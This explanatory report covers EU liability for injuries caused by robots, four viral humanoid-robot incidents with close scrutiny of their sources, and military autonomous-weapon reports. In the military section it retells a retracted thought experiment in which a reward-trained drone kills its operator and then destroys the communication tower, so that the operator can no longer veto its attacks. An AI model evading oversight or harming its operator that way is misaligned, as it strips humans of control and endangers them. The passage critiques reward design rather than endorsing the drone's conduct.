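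She can also argue that a defect is excessively difficult to prove, because the robot's controller is learned and there is no log. To show that a defect is likely, she would use the video and the two other reports, which would carry more weight if all three robots had the same software version. Once the court accepts a defect, it can also presume that the defect caused her injury, because a swinging arm typically causes injuries like hers.

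The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumptions. Motor data on its servers might show that she walked into the arm while it was still. Impact tests might show that the arm could not hit hard enough to break a cheekbone. Saying that nobody knows why the arm moved would not be enough. Without a log, the manufacturer may have lost the evidence most likely to clear its robot, so it has a good reason to build robots that keep logs.

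The manufacturer could also use the development risk defence. It would have to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available, either at the time of sale or while the product was within its control. Germany allows this defence for robots and Finland does not, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The manufacturer might argue that no test could have predicted this swing. The owner could reply that the defect was the lack of a force limit or an independent stop for the arm, both of which engineers already knew how to build.

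If she wins through a presumption, the court will have decided who pays without establishing why the arm moved, so the judgment would not be evidence that the controller overrode her command.

### If a remote operator was steering

Hill Dickinson's *Humanoid robots and the law* (2026) states that most humanoids are still remotely operated rather than autonomous. The session records might therefore show that an employee of the manufacturer was steering the arm when it hit the owner.

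The Directive does not apply to services as such, but it treats a digital service as part of a product if the product could not perform one of its functions without that service and the service is within the manufacturer's control. The preamble's examples, such as a voice assistant and traffic data for a navigation system, are automated, so it is unclear whether the rule also covers a person steering a robot. If it does, the owner could argue that an unsafe remote service made the robot defective. If it does not, the employee's mistake is not a defect in the robot, and the owner would need a claim under ordinary national law. She would usually have to prove that the employee was careless, without the help of the Directive's presumptions.

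Even then, the robot might have another defect. A household robot may be defective if its force limit is high enough for a remote operator to break someone's cheekbone, or if its arm keeps swinging after the connection drops. If such a defect contributed to the injury, the manufacturer would be liable for all of it, even if the operator worked for another company and was also to blame. If the injured owner's young son had been steering the robot with an app, the court could reduce the manufacturer's liability, because the Directive allows a reduction when someone for whom the injured person is responsible was at fault.

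In 2022 the European Commission also proposed making some fault-based claims easier. Its AI Liability Directive would have given people harmed by AI systems better access to evidence and a rebuttable presumption of causation. The Commission abandoned the proposal in February 2025 because lawmakers could not agree, according to Osborne Clarke's *Physical AI and strict liability* (2026). The directive might not have covered a purely human mistake at the controls, but it could have helped a guest injured by a hotel's careless use of an autonomous robot. To claim against the hotel, the guest will normally have to prove the hotel's fault under national law.

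### Speculative claims, trade secrets and vague terms

Companies worry that people will sue first and look for a defect afterwards. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, expects the Directive to lead to more claims. Germany's Bundesrat, which represents the states, proposed explicitly banning "fishing expeditions" and requiring requests for evidence to be more specific, but the Bundestag, the elected parliament, adopted neither proposal, according to A&O Shearman. Under the Directive, a claimant still needs evidence that makes her claim plausible and can obtain only what is necessary and proportionate, so an owner who had only read about accidents with other robots should not get the manufacturer's files.

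At a hearing in April 2026, the law professor Gerhard Wagner argued that disclosure could prevent hopeless lawsuits, because a manufacturer has a reason to show evidence in its favor early. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026) reports that he therefore saw little need for the pre-trial right to disclosure that a consumer federation wanted. His argument is weaker when the evidence would hurt the manufacturer, because the robot's owner then has to take on the cost and risk of a lawsuit before she can see the log.

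The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry told the same hearing that the draft lacked procedural safeguards for trade secrets, and that this could make products more expensive and Germany less attractive to businesses. The Bundestag later added a procedure in which an independent expert can examine material such as source code or training data. The other side's lawyers can see the expert's evidence, but their clients cannot, at least initially. The procedure addresses much of the chamber's complaint, although the injured owner may have to trust her lawyer's judgement about evidence she cannot see.

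The German Bar Association objected to the new presumptions and to the number of undefined legal terms. One such term is "excessive difficulties", for which Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording. Reed Smith thinks their wording may conflict with the Directive's ban on stricter or weaker national rules. Under the preamble, courts should judge difficulty case by case, and the defendant can contest it. Courts will probably need several years of rulings to make the term predictable.

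Manufacturers have another reason to dislike this presumption, because a company whose controller is hard to understand can face it even after disclosing everything it has. But the company chose that controller and knows far more about it than the owner does, and the owner must still show that a defect is likely. The presumption also encourages manufacturers to build robots whose movements they can explain.

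### Which countries adopted national law in time

EU countries had to write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. At least four adopted their laws in time. Hungary's parliament did so in December 2025 and Lithuania's in June 2026, and Croatia followed in July, according to Reed Smith. Germany published its law on 27 October. Slovakia and the Netherlands had bills before parliament in late summer and may also have passed them.

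Many other member states were likely to miss the deadline, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). Spain was still at an early stage in October. Ireland's government said it would meet the deadline, but Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported on 4 December that the government had not published a draft.

The Commission can begin proceedings against a government that misses a directive's deadline by sending it a formal letter. It did this over other directives in September and gave governments two months to respond, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026). Such proceedings would not help an injured robot owner much. A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so in a country without a new law she could only ask the court to interpret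 the existing law in line with the Directive as far as possible. If the court could not interpret the old law to include a presumption, she might have to seek compensation from the state for adopting the new law too late.

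## Videos of humanoid robots striking people

Someone hurt by a robot may have a video of the accident but no event log, like the owner in the German example. A video can show how a robot moved, but it seldom shows why. The public has little more than video of four widely reported incidents in which humanoid robots appeared to strike at people.

### The festival crowd in Taishan

In February 2025, the Chinese manufacturer Unitree was showing its H1 humanoids at a lantern festival in Taishan, southern China, when one walked up to the crowd barrier. Carl Strathearn and Emilia Sobolewska, researchers at Edinburgh Napier University, wrote on ScienceAlert that it then seemed to lunge at an elderly woman and nearly headbutted her. Security staff dragged the robot back, and nobody reported an injury. The organisers reportedly called the event a "simple robot failure" and said the robot had passed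 earlier safety tests, according to the Daily Mail's *Chilling moment humanoid robot 'attacks' crowd at Chinese festival* (2025).

Users steer an H1 with a handheld joystick, so a person was probably controlling this one. Strathearn and Sobolewska criticise the media for blaming AI, and note that owners can add only limited AI functions, such as recognising a face. But their argument is based on how people normally operate H1s, not on a record of what this operator did. The operator may have pushed the joystick the wrong way, the robot may have tripped, or a sensor or program may have failed.

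Other accounts differ on where and when it happened. The Daily Mail gives Tianjin and 9 February, while OODA Loop's *Tianjin Robot Incident Raises Alarm Over Public Safety and Robotics* gives Tianjin and 6 February. tech360.tv's *Humanoid Robot’s Sudden Movement at Chinese Spring Festival Sparks Safety Debate* (2025) places it at the state broadcaster's Spring Festival Gala. The confusion may have begun because the names Tianjin and Taishan look similar in English, though the two places are about 1,900 km apart. Anyone who wanted the robot's log would first have to establish at which event the incident happened.

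### The boy at a show in Xinjiang

On 1 June 2026 a humanoid robot in a blue clown wig was performing martial-arts moves for families at a tourist attraction in Xinjiang, in north-western China. It spun, extended a leg and hit a boy in the abdomen. It then staggered back a few steps and continued its routine, according to the Greek news site Enikos. The boy doubled up in pain, but his mother said he was not seriously hurt.

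The robot was probably a Unitree G1. The G1 weighs about 70 pounds, and its joints can produce more than 100 newton-metres of torque, according to Futurism figures repeated in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026). If the leg is about 0.6 metres long, 100 newton-metres would push the foot with roughly 170 N (100/0.6). That is above the industrial limit for sustained pressing on an adult's abdomen, and a swinging foot can hit much harder than it can push.

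The boy's parents complained that the robot was not autonomous but operated by staff, according to RT en Español's *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026). They could have seen an employee holding a controller without knowing what it did. The employee may have started a fixed routine, or triggered the kick without noticing the boy. According to the subheading of Prada's article, engineers said the robot was working "as intended", but the article doesn't name or quote any engineers.

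NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral*, citing Shanghai Daily, reports that the mother thought the staff were slow to react. The parents reported the kick to the police, according to TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026). Whatever caused the kick, the children were standing within the robot's reach, with no clear barrier between them and it. EU law requires protective measures even when a company demonstrates an uncertified machine at a trade fair.

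### The engineer in Shaoxing

On 7 September 2026 a robot kicked the remote control out of an engineer's hand during a demonstration in Shaoxing, in eastern China, but nobody was hurt. According to adn Noticias' *¿Ataque de robot humanoide?* (2026), the engineer started the robot's program, and a few seconds later it made a series of rapid movements, came towards him and kicked the controller away. He dodged another movement, picked up the controller and moved away, and the robot finished with what looked like a martial-arts bow. Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency, reports instead that the engineer avoided the first kick and lost the controller to the second.

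This clip comes closest to the definition of autonomy risk, because the person in danger was the robot's operator. But he had started the program himself, and no report mentions the robot disobeying a command.

Published accounts of the cause conflict. RT en Español's *Un robot fuera de control protagoniza un momento insólito durante una prueba* (2026) reports that the developers blamed either a failure in the control system's feedback or a badly calibrated motion sensor, but Khaama Press reported that neither the developers nor the authorities had announced a cause. The developers' identity is also unclear. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026) attributes the robot to researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences but gives no source.

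The kick knocked the controller out of the engineer's hand, and he was without it for a few seconds. If it had the only stop button, he could not have stopped the robot during that time. A second person with a separate stop control, standing out of the robot's reach, would have reduced that danger whatever caused the kick.

The clip is easy to confuse with one from December 2025, in which a Unitree G1 kicked an engineer during a test. The OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) describes that robot as able to imitate movements in real time. If it was copying the engineer, it may have kicked him while reproducing one of his own movements.

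### The shop in Saratov

Volga Store, an electronics shop in the Russian city of Saratov, said on Instagram on 2 September 2026 that its robot shop assistant, Syoma, had got out of control the day before and tried to attack a customer. The shop joked that Syoma's emotions were being restarted, and that the customer had escaped with a slight fright and perhaps a new iPhone, according to Aktuálně.cz's *Choval se jako opilý. Robot napadl zákazníka, rval se i s personálem*.

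In the security footage, a man offers the robot his hand, gets no response and pushes it. The robot then moves towards him, kicking and punching, while employees try to restrain it. It stopped when an employee pressed the power button on its back, according to the news site Charter97. Neither the shop nor the Vietnamese newspaper Kiến Thức reported an injury. The newspaper noted that the manufacturer had not given an official cause.

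Several outlets, including the Russian technology site iXBT, said the scene may have been staged. The Daily Mail found no confirmation that the incident was real rather than a publicity stunt, according to the Ukrainian broadcaster TSN. The shop often uses Syoma in its advertising, including a series of comic videos in which the robot goes on a date. The joking announcement would suit another advertisement, although a shop might also joke to play down a real accident. Nobody has established whether someone was steering the robot.

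### What is known about each incident

| | Taishan, February 2025 | Xinjiang, June 2026 | Shaoxing, September 2026 | Saratov, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the footage shows | A lunge towards a woman behind a barrier | A spinning kick that hits a boy | Kicks towards an engineer, one of which hits his controller | Kicks and punches towards a man who had pushed the robot |
| Who was in control | Probably a person with a joystick | Staff, according to the parents | The engineer, who started the program | Unknown |
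| Response from those responsible | Organisers reportedly blamed a robot failure | Conflicting or unsourced claims; parents went to the police | Conflicting reports about whether the developers gave a cause | A joking post by the shop |
| Injuries | None reported | Pain, but no serious injury | None | None reported |
| Main explanations still open | Operator error, a stumble, a sensor or software fault | A fixed routine, operator error, a fault | A fixed routine with the engineer too close, a sensor or control fault | A staged scene, remote control, a stored routine, faulty balance recovery |
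| Suspicion of staging | None reported | None reported | None reported, though people also shared the clip as a showcase | Yes |

Nobody has published an event log for any of the four cases, so interference and a contrary decision also remain possible, though no specific evidence supports either.

No official investigation into any of the four incidents is known. The parents' report to the police in Xinjiang might have led to one, but no outcome is public. The causes of all four incidents therefore remain unverified.

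In another case, videos showed a woman shouting in Cantonese at a robot as it raised its arms. The police stated that the robot had not touched or injured her, although she asked for hospital treatment, according to stol.it's *Humanoider Roboter schockt chinesische Fußgängerin*. This was probably the Macao incident that Hong Kong's legislators discussed in June 2026. One legislator asked whether the government would require developers to keep records of their algorithms' decisions, TVB News reported. The technology secretary promised to monitor the technology and act as necessary, but did not commit to requiring such records.

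### Balance recovery and stored routines

A humanoid that someone has pushed must step in the direction it is falling. A common simplified model treats the robot as an upside-down pendulum. To come to rest, it must place its foot v√(h/g) from the point below its centre of mass, where *v* is its speed after the push, *h* the height of its centre of mass and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. With a centre of mass 0.7 metres high and a speed of 0.5 metres per second, that is about 13 cm. The robot may also swing its arms to steady itself, and the quick step and flailing arms together can look like the start of a fight.

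Kiến Thức suggests that the robot in the Saratov video may have been trying to recover its balance. That could explain its first movements, but a push to the chest tips a robot backwards, so a correct recovery step would have taken it away from the customer. A robot recovering its balance would have advanced on him only if it overcorrected or misjudged which way it was falling, an error Kiến Thức allows for. The repeated kicks and punches that followed fit a stored martial-arts routine better. An employee could have started the routine by remote control, or the push could have triggered it automatically.

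A stumble is more plausible in Taishan, where the movement was brief and the robot was already walking towards the crowd. Poor balance control can also produce violent movements that last longer. In a test reported in May 2025, an H1 thrashed about and knocked over the computer controlling it. The OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025) attributes the movements to badly tuned balancing algorithms, and heise's *Malfunction* considers an error in the code likely. When a controller overcorrects, it creates a new imbalance that it then has to correct, so the movements can grow more violent even though no part of the program is aimed at a person.

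The simplest explanation for the Xinjiang and Shaoxing incidents is that the robots were running a stored routine. Both were performing martial-arts moves and carried on after hitting something. The Bulgarian site Taralej reports that the Shaoxing robot did not change its behaviour after the kick, and considers a programmed movement and too little distance the more likely cause. If this explanation is right, someone chose the kick in advance, and the mistake was letting a person stand within its reach.

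An investigator could check whether the kick was choreographed, even without the event log, by comparing the clip with another performance of the same routine. If the robot makes the same kick at the same point with nobody in front of it, the kick was almost certainly part of the choreography. Video at 30 frames per second would allow a comparison to within about 0.03 seconds. A match would not show who started the routine or why nobody moved the boy back. Different timing would be harder to interpret, since a stumble, a new software version or an operator command could all cause it.

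### How movement became "attack" and "revenge"

The word "attack" implies that the robot had a target, and none of the four videos can show that it did. The Daily Mail put "attacks" in quotation marks in its headline about the festival. The OECD's entry on the same event, *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee* (2025), uses the word without quotation marks. Its summary states as fact that the robot "attacked a festival-goer", but attributes the movement to a programming or sensor error.

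Headlines about the Shaoxing kick also overstated the evidence. Organiser's *Humanoid robot's attack-like moves spark safety concerns in China* (2026) has a fairly cautious title, but its web address contains the words "humanoid robot attacks its own engineer". Libero's *Robot sferra un calcio a un ingegnere durante un collaudo in Cina* has a headline in which the robot knocks the engineer down, but in the article the kick misses him and hits only the controller.

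The Saratov shop used the word "attack" before journalists did. RT then posted that the robot "glitches and ATTACKS customer", and the Bosnian Serb broadcaster ATV embedded the post. Charter97 wrote that the robot had decided to answer the man's rudeness, and Tom's Guide asked in the headline of *Humanoid robot fights back after man pushes it in store* whether an uprising had begun. These versions gave the robot a motive, but all relied on the same security footage and on a shop that benefited from the attention.

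The Romanian article *Un robot umanoid era să ia la bătaie clienții unui magazin* cautions that the footage doesn't show that the robot, Syoma, understood the push as an attack. It also describes how viewers came to see revenge in the video. The order of events makes revenge persuasive because, between people, a push usually explains the punch that follows it. But an employee with a remote control could produce the same sequence by pressing a button just after the push.

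### How two public collections handle these reports

The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which also lists the Figure AI lawsuit, groups news articles into entries. Software generates a summary of each event and a reason for classing it as an "incident", in which harm has occurred, or a "hazard", in which harm is only possible. The OECD labels this text as AI-generated and warns readers not to report the information as the official view of the OECD or its member countries.

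The software sometimes applies the two labels inconsistently. It classified the Taishan lunge as an incident because the malfunction led to "a harm or injury risk", although the entry records that nobody had reported an injury. A risk without harm sounds more like a hazard, but the entry also lists psychological harm, and the crowd may well have been frightened. In *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events*, the software counted damage to the robot itself as harm to property. *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* fits the incident label better, because a robot reportedly collided with and injured an elderly spectator in Chengdu.

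A simple count of the monitor's incidents therefore gives a fright, a broken robot and an injured person equal weight. The number of entries also differs from the number of events, because some entries cover more than one. The Chengdu entry includes a robot that fell over on a stage in Shenzhen, and the Beijing entry covers several malfunctions. Nor do the labels show whether a robot acted autonomously. The explanation for the Taishan label refers to the robot's aggressive behaviour but doesn't address whether a person with a joystick caused it.

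The AI Incident Database, a separate public collection, gives a more cautious account of the kick in Xinjiang. *Incident 1536* names its human editor and describes the robot as "likely" a G1 that "reportedly" struck the boy. The entry states that nobody has established the exact cause, and lists remote-control systems among the technologies that may have been involved. It also describes the roles of the manufacturer and the venue as alleged.

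The database places five reports about the boy under a single incident, which helps prevent double counting. Its rules also allow editors to add a later case as a "variant" of the first if it has the same causes, harms and AI system. But someone who counted only numbered incidents would miss the variants. The rule is also hard to apply to the Xinjiang kick, because its cause is unknown and an editor could not tell whether a second kick had the same cause.

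More careful wording does not make the sources independent evidence. Four of the five reports describe the same kick, and the fifth is an article about robot insurance. The database also keeps the original headlines, including the Daily Mail's.

### When a weak report is still useful

An unverified report can reveal a hazard before anyone has established the cause. In May 2026, about a month before the boy's injury, a robot fell during a school sports day in Xinjiang and began making kung-fu kicks near the performers, according to NDTV. An organiser who saw that clip could have put a barrier in front of the next show without knowing what went wrong. Waymo's school bus recall also began with a media report of an incident that had hurt nobody.

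A regulator can reasonably use a credible video to request records or to require more distance from the robots at public shows. Requiring proof of the cause first would delay these precautions, and without the robot's logs the cause might never be proved. The regulator would need much better evidence to conclude that a particular controller had decided to act against its operator.

Repetition can make a clip seem to prove more than it does. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that a robot's own decision caused a kick, which is odds of 1 to 19. If such footage is twice as likely when the robot decided to kick as when something else caused the kick, the clip raises the odds to 2 to 19, or about 10%. Five articles about the same clip leave the probability at about 10%. A reader who mistook them for five independent pieces of evidence would double the odds five times, to 32 to 19, or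 about 63%.

Much of the coverage consists of this kind of repetition. Khaama Press and Taralej both relied on Fox News for the Shaoxing kick, and Enikos relied on the New York Post for the one in Xinjiang. Articles also present separate events as if they formed a pattern. The Greek news site Newsbeast raised the possibility that the Saratov scene was staged, then listed earlier cases of unpredictable robots, including a dancing robot that broke dishes in a California restaurant. Such a list can show that people repeatedly stand too close to moving robots, but it is not evidence of a common cause, and including a staged scene would only cause confusion.

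Humanoid manufacturers told the Wall Street Journal that they knew of no case in which a humanoid had seriously hurt or killed someone, according to Humanoid.guide's *Humanoid safety risks draw scrutiny as robots get heavier*, which summarises the newspaper's report of 4 July 2026. None of the four incidents contradicts this statement, including the two that happened later. The statement is a reason to doubt headlines that suggest humanoids are already causing serious casualties.

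But the manufacturers have an interest in the answer, and they may not hear about every injury. The statement also omits minor injuries and the number of hours the robots have spent near people. Some have worked only behind barriers. Agility's robots at one car parts factory operate inside a Plexiglas cage, so a lack of injuries there is little evidence of how safe they would be outside it. The robots are also getting heavier, and some now weigh nearly 200 pounds, almost three times as much as the G1, the model that probably kicked the boy in Xinjiang.

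## Military reports of weapons acting on their own

Armed forces keep many weapons records secret, so people who argue about autonomous weapons often cite the same few reports. Three of the best known are a US colonel's story about a drone that killed its operator, a UN report's passage on drones in Libya, and accounts of an accident with an anti-aircraft gun in South Africa. Only the colonel's story, which describes events that never happened, involves a machine overriding its operator.

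### The drone that killed its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The Society's summary of the event, Robinson and Bridgewater's *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, reported that he had described "one simulated test" of a drone tasked with finding and destroying anti-aircraft missile sites. In his account, a human made the final decision on each attack, but training had rewarded the drone for destroying sites, so the software treated the human's refusals as obstacles and attacked the operator. When the trainers penalised that, the drone destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to restrain it (quoted in Aviacionline's *USAF official denies that AI-controlled drone has turned against its human operator*).

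On 1 June The Guardian (2023) reported that a drone had "decided to 'kill' its operator" in a virtual test staged by the US military. The trade publication Defence Connect also presented the test as real, under the headline *Skynet goes rogue*. Within days, Hamilton told the Society that he had "misspoken". According to the correction reproduced in Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer*, the scenario was a thought experiment from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," Hamilton said, adding that nobody needed to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. He also said the Air Force had not tested any armed AI in this way, in reality or in simulation.

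The correction reached only some of the story's readers. Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator* corrected the site's earlier article. A policy organisation that collects news about companies and human rights listed the Guardian's later report, with the retraction in its first line, under the title *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI*. But someone had already sent the Guardian's first story to a policy mailing list, whose archive contains the uncorrected version.

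Hamilton's story is therefore weaker evidence than even a staged test. Whether it is plausible, as he claims, is a separate question. Suppose a drone earns one point for each missile site it destroys. It finds ten sites, and the operator forbids attacks on four of them. Obeying earns six points, while silencing the operator could earn ten. A 20-point penalty for killing the operator would make killing a losing choice, but destroying the communication tower would still earn ten.

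Removing the operator or the radio link helps the drone only if it may fire when it receives no reply. If it needs a "go" for every target, it can't earn any further points once either is gone. The designers could also deduct points for destroying a forbidden site. Hamilton's scenario is a reasonable warning about badly chosen rewards, but it depends on several design mistakes at once and does not show how likely a military is to make them.

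### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2021 a panel of independent experts monitoring UN sanctions on Libya published a 548-page report. A short passage concerns fighting in 2020, when the UN-recognised government drove the commander Khalifa Haftar's forces back from Tripoli. The passage mentions the Kargu-2, a small four-rotor drone made by the Turkish company STM. The Kargu-2 is a loitering munition, a weapon that can circle an area before it dives at a target and explodes.

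The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reprints the passage in its legal casebook, under the title *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The Panel wrote that drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's convoys and retreating soldiers. It attributed these attacks to uncrewed combat aircraft "or" lethal autonomous weapons, with the Kargu-2 as its example, and to other loitering munitions. It said the autonomous systems were "programmed to attack targets" even without a data link to the operator, which it called "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

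The "or" leaves open whether an autonomous weapon or a remotely piloted aircraft carried out any particular attack. "Programmed to attack" describes what the weapons could do without a data link, but the passage does not state that a Kargu-2 struck without one. Even if one did, a person might have chosen its target before launch. The Panel also wrote that Haftar's forces had suffered "significant casualties" while both kinds of weapon harassed them, but, as commentary in the ICRC casebook points out, it did not say outright that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. The commentary also notes that the drone can steer itself or fly under manual control.

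STM's statements do not settle the question. The company had described the Kargu as using machine learning to select and engage targets, according to The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time*. After the UN report, STM denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. Both statements could be true if the software picks out possible targets and a person has to confirm the attack. STM had a commercial reason to advertise the drone's abilities and a political reason to play them down. A log of the drone's operating mode and the operator's last command would be much better evidence, but none is public.

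Journalists mostly kept the word "may" but changed other parts of the claim. The Independent's headline adds "without being instructed to", although the Panel had written that someone programmed the weapons to attack. The headline of Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* adds that the drone may have killed people, and with "no human input". In Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021), the weapons researcher Zachary Kallenborn wrote more carefully that such an event "would represent" a new chapter in autonomous weapons.

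Lawyers and policy specialists also differed in how much of this caution they kept. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal analysis published at the US military academy at West Point, refers to a "possible use" and notes that the deaths are uncertain. The ICRC's casebook is equally cautious in its commentary, but the title of the entry presents the use of autonomous weapons as a fact. This matters because the ICRC is one of the main organisations calling for a treaty, and a reader may cite the title without reading the commentary.

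Even if a Kargu-2 did find and kill soldiers without a data link, it was attacking the side its operators had sent it to attack. That would be an important event in the history of war, but the weapon would not have acted against its operators.

### The anti-aircraft gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007, a twin-barrelled 35 mm Oerlikon gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured 15 during an exercise at the army's Lohatla training centre. *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007) described a "wildly swinging" computerised gun that sprayed hundreds of explosive shells until it emptied its two 250-round magazines. An officer risked her life trying to stop it. Four days after the accident, Defence Minister Mosiuoa Lekota told parliament that the burst lasted one-eighth of a second, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs*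 (2007).

The accounts that the gun fired for an eighth of a second and that it fired 500 shells cannot both be right, because it would have had to fire 4,000 shells a second. An officer also could not have intervened in that time, although she might have tried to stop the gun turning before or after it fired. The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007) combined the two accounts anyway, reporting that the gun fired for an eighth of a second and then ran out of ammunition.

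People suggested several causes in the first week. An army spokesman assumed a mechanical problem and said the gun had apparently jammed before it "opened fire uncontrollably". ITWeb, a South African technology site, reported that the military was also looking into a software glitch. Lekota told parliament that technicians had finished repairing the gun immediately before the accident, so a repair mistake was also possible. A defence policy blog repeated a suspicion that the army had rushed the gun's upgrades in the 1990s. The blog's headline, *Robot kills 9, injuries 14*, called the gun a robot, although the text presented the software explanation only as a question.

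A military board of inquiry and the police investigated separately, and the police used forensic experts, according to the minister's statement, *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (2007). On 25 January 2008 Lekota announced that the board had found a mechanical failure in gun number 124. According to Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, the failure occurred where the lever that selects hand or motor operation met the traverse mechanism, which turns the gun sideways. The army reportedly traced the failure to a sheared pin the size of a matchstick and accused the manufacturer of keeping the weakness secret, but the army was a party to that dispute. Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, reported that both inquiries ruled out human negligence and a software glitch.

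A failure in the traverse mechanism would explain why the barrels turned towards the other guns, which stood in a line 20 metres apart. According to the official findings, then, the cause was a fault and not control software aiming at the soldiers. A retired general led the army's inquiry into its own weapon, so it matters that the police agreed. The soldiers' union had wanted more independent scrutiny. According to Sowetan's *Doubts over weapons safety* (2007), it demanded in December that the army withdraw all similar weapons until independent ballistics experts had certified them.

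Neither the union's demand nor the army's main precaution depended on the gun having made a decision. According to a reply to parliament published by People's Assembly, the military had stopped firing all its 35 mm anti-aircraft weapons until it knew the cause. Citing the October 2007 reports as evidence that a robot turned on its crew leaves out the January 2008 findings.

### What the US military requires before use

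The EU Machinery Regulation does not cover military machines. The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which was first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Breaking Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the revision, called it "not a major policy change" and said it did not prohibit any particular weapon.

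The directive requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force. A commander might exercise that judgment by choosing the area, time and type of target before launch, without anyone approving each strike. The directive does not require a human in the loop, and it includes an approval procedure for weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. A Pentagon official nevertheless told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

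In that procedure, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review. Some weapons are exempt, including systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if a person supervises them and they target objects such as missiles rather than people. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's general design and testing requirements.

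The directive requires the military to test hardware and software under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected, resists interference and completes its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended. If the weapon cannot stay within those limits, it must stop the attack or ask the operator for further input. Operators need clear controls for switching functions on and off. The directive does not specify a failure rate for "sufficient confidence", although it makes one senior official responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. A fixed rate would be hard to prove because earlier test results become less relevant when an enemy changes tactics.

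The directive mainly concerns the "unintended engagement". The 2012 version, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, defines this as force that damages people or objects the operators "did not intend to be the targets", including excessive harm to civilians. Possible causes include jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations. Like the 1975 test for vehicle defects, the definition depends on the result, so a commander can act on an unintended engagement without first proving why the weapon fired.

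US policy did not cover STM's drone or the South African gun, but applying its provisions to all three reports shows what each would involve.

| Provision | Hamilton's imagined drone | Kargu-2, as the UN Panel described it | Lohatla gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgement over force | Breached, because the drone defeats the operator's veto | Could be met if a commander set the targets and area before launch | A broken part took control away from the crew |
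| Stay within limits, or stop and ask | Breached if the drone treats silence as permission | The drone would have to stop by itself, since it might have no link for asking | A physical limit on how far the barrels could turn would help |
| Realistic testing | Should reveal that the rewards favour removing the operator | Should measure how often the drone misidentifies people | Should include failures of the traverse mechanism |
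| Unintended engagement | Yes | Only if it hit people or objects that the operators had not meant to attack | Yes |

In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego asked how the Pentagon would protect soldiers and allies if the revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). The deadline passed on 3 September, and it is unconfirmed whether the Pentagon has issued a new version. A Senate committee has approved a draft defence bill that would write the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

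The military may not always follow its own AI policies. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on four of the projects said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Those principles come from a 2021 memo, not from Directive 3000.09, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Even so, the answers are a reason not to assume that a written requirement has been carried out.

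### The UN talks of November 2026

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, so an army must still distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm. Countries disagree about whether to add specific prohibitions.

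The treaty's 128 member states ended their latest review conference in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. They gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted countries to finish a binding agreement by the end of 2026. A proposal by Brazil, Austria and five other countries to start formal treaty negotiations failed.

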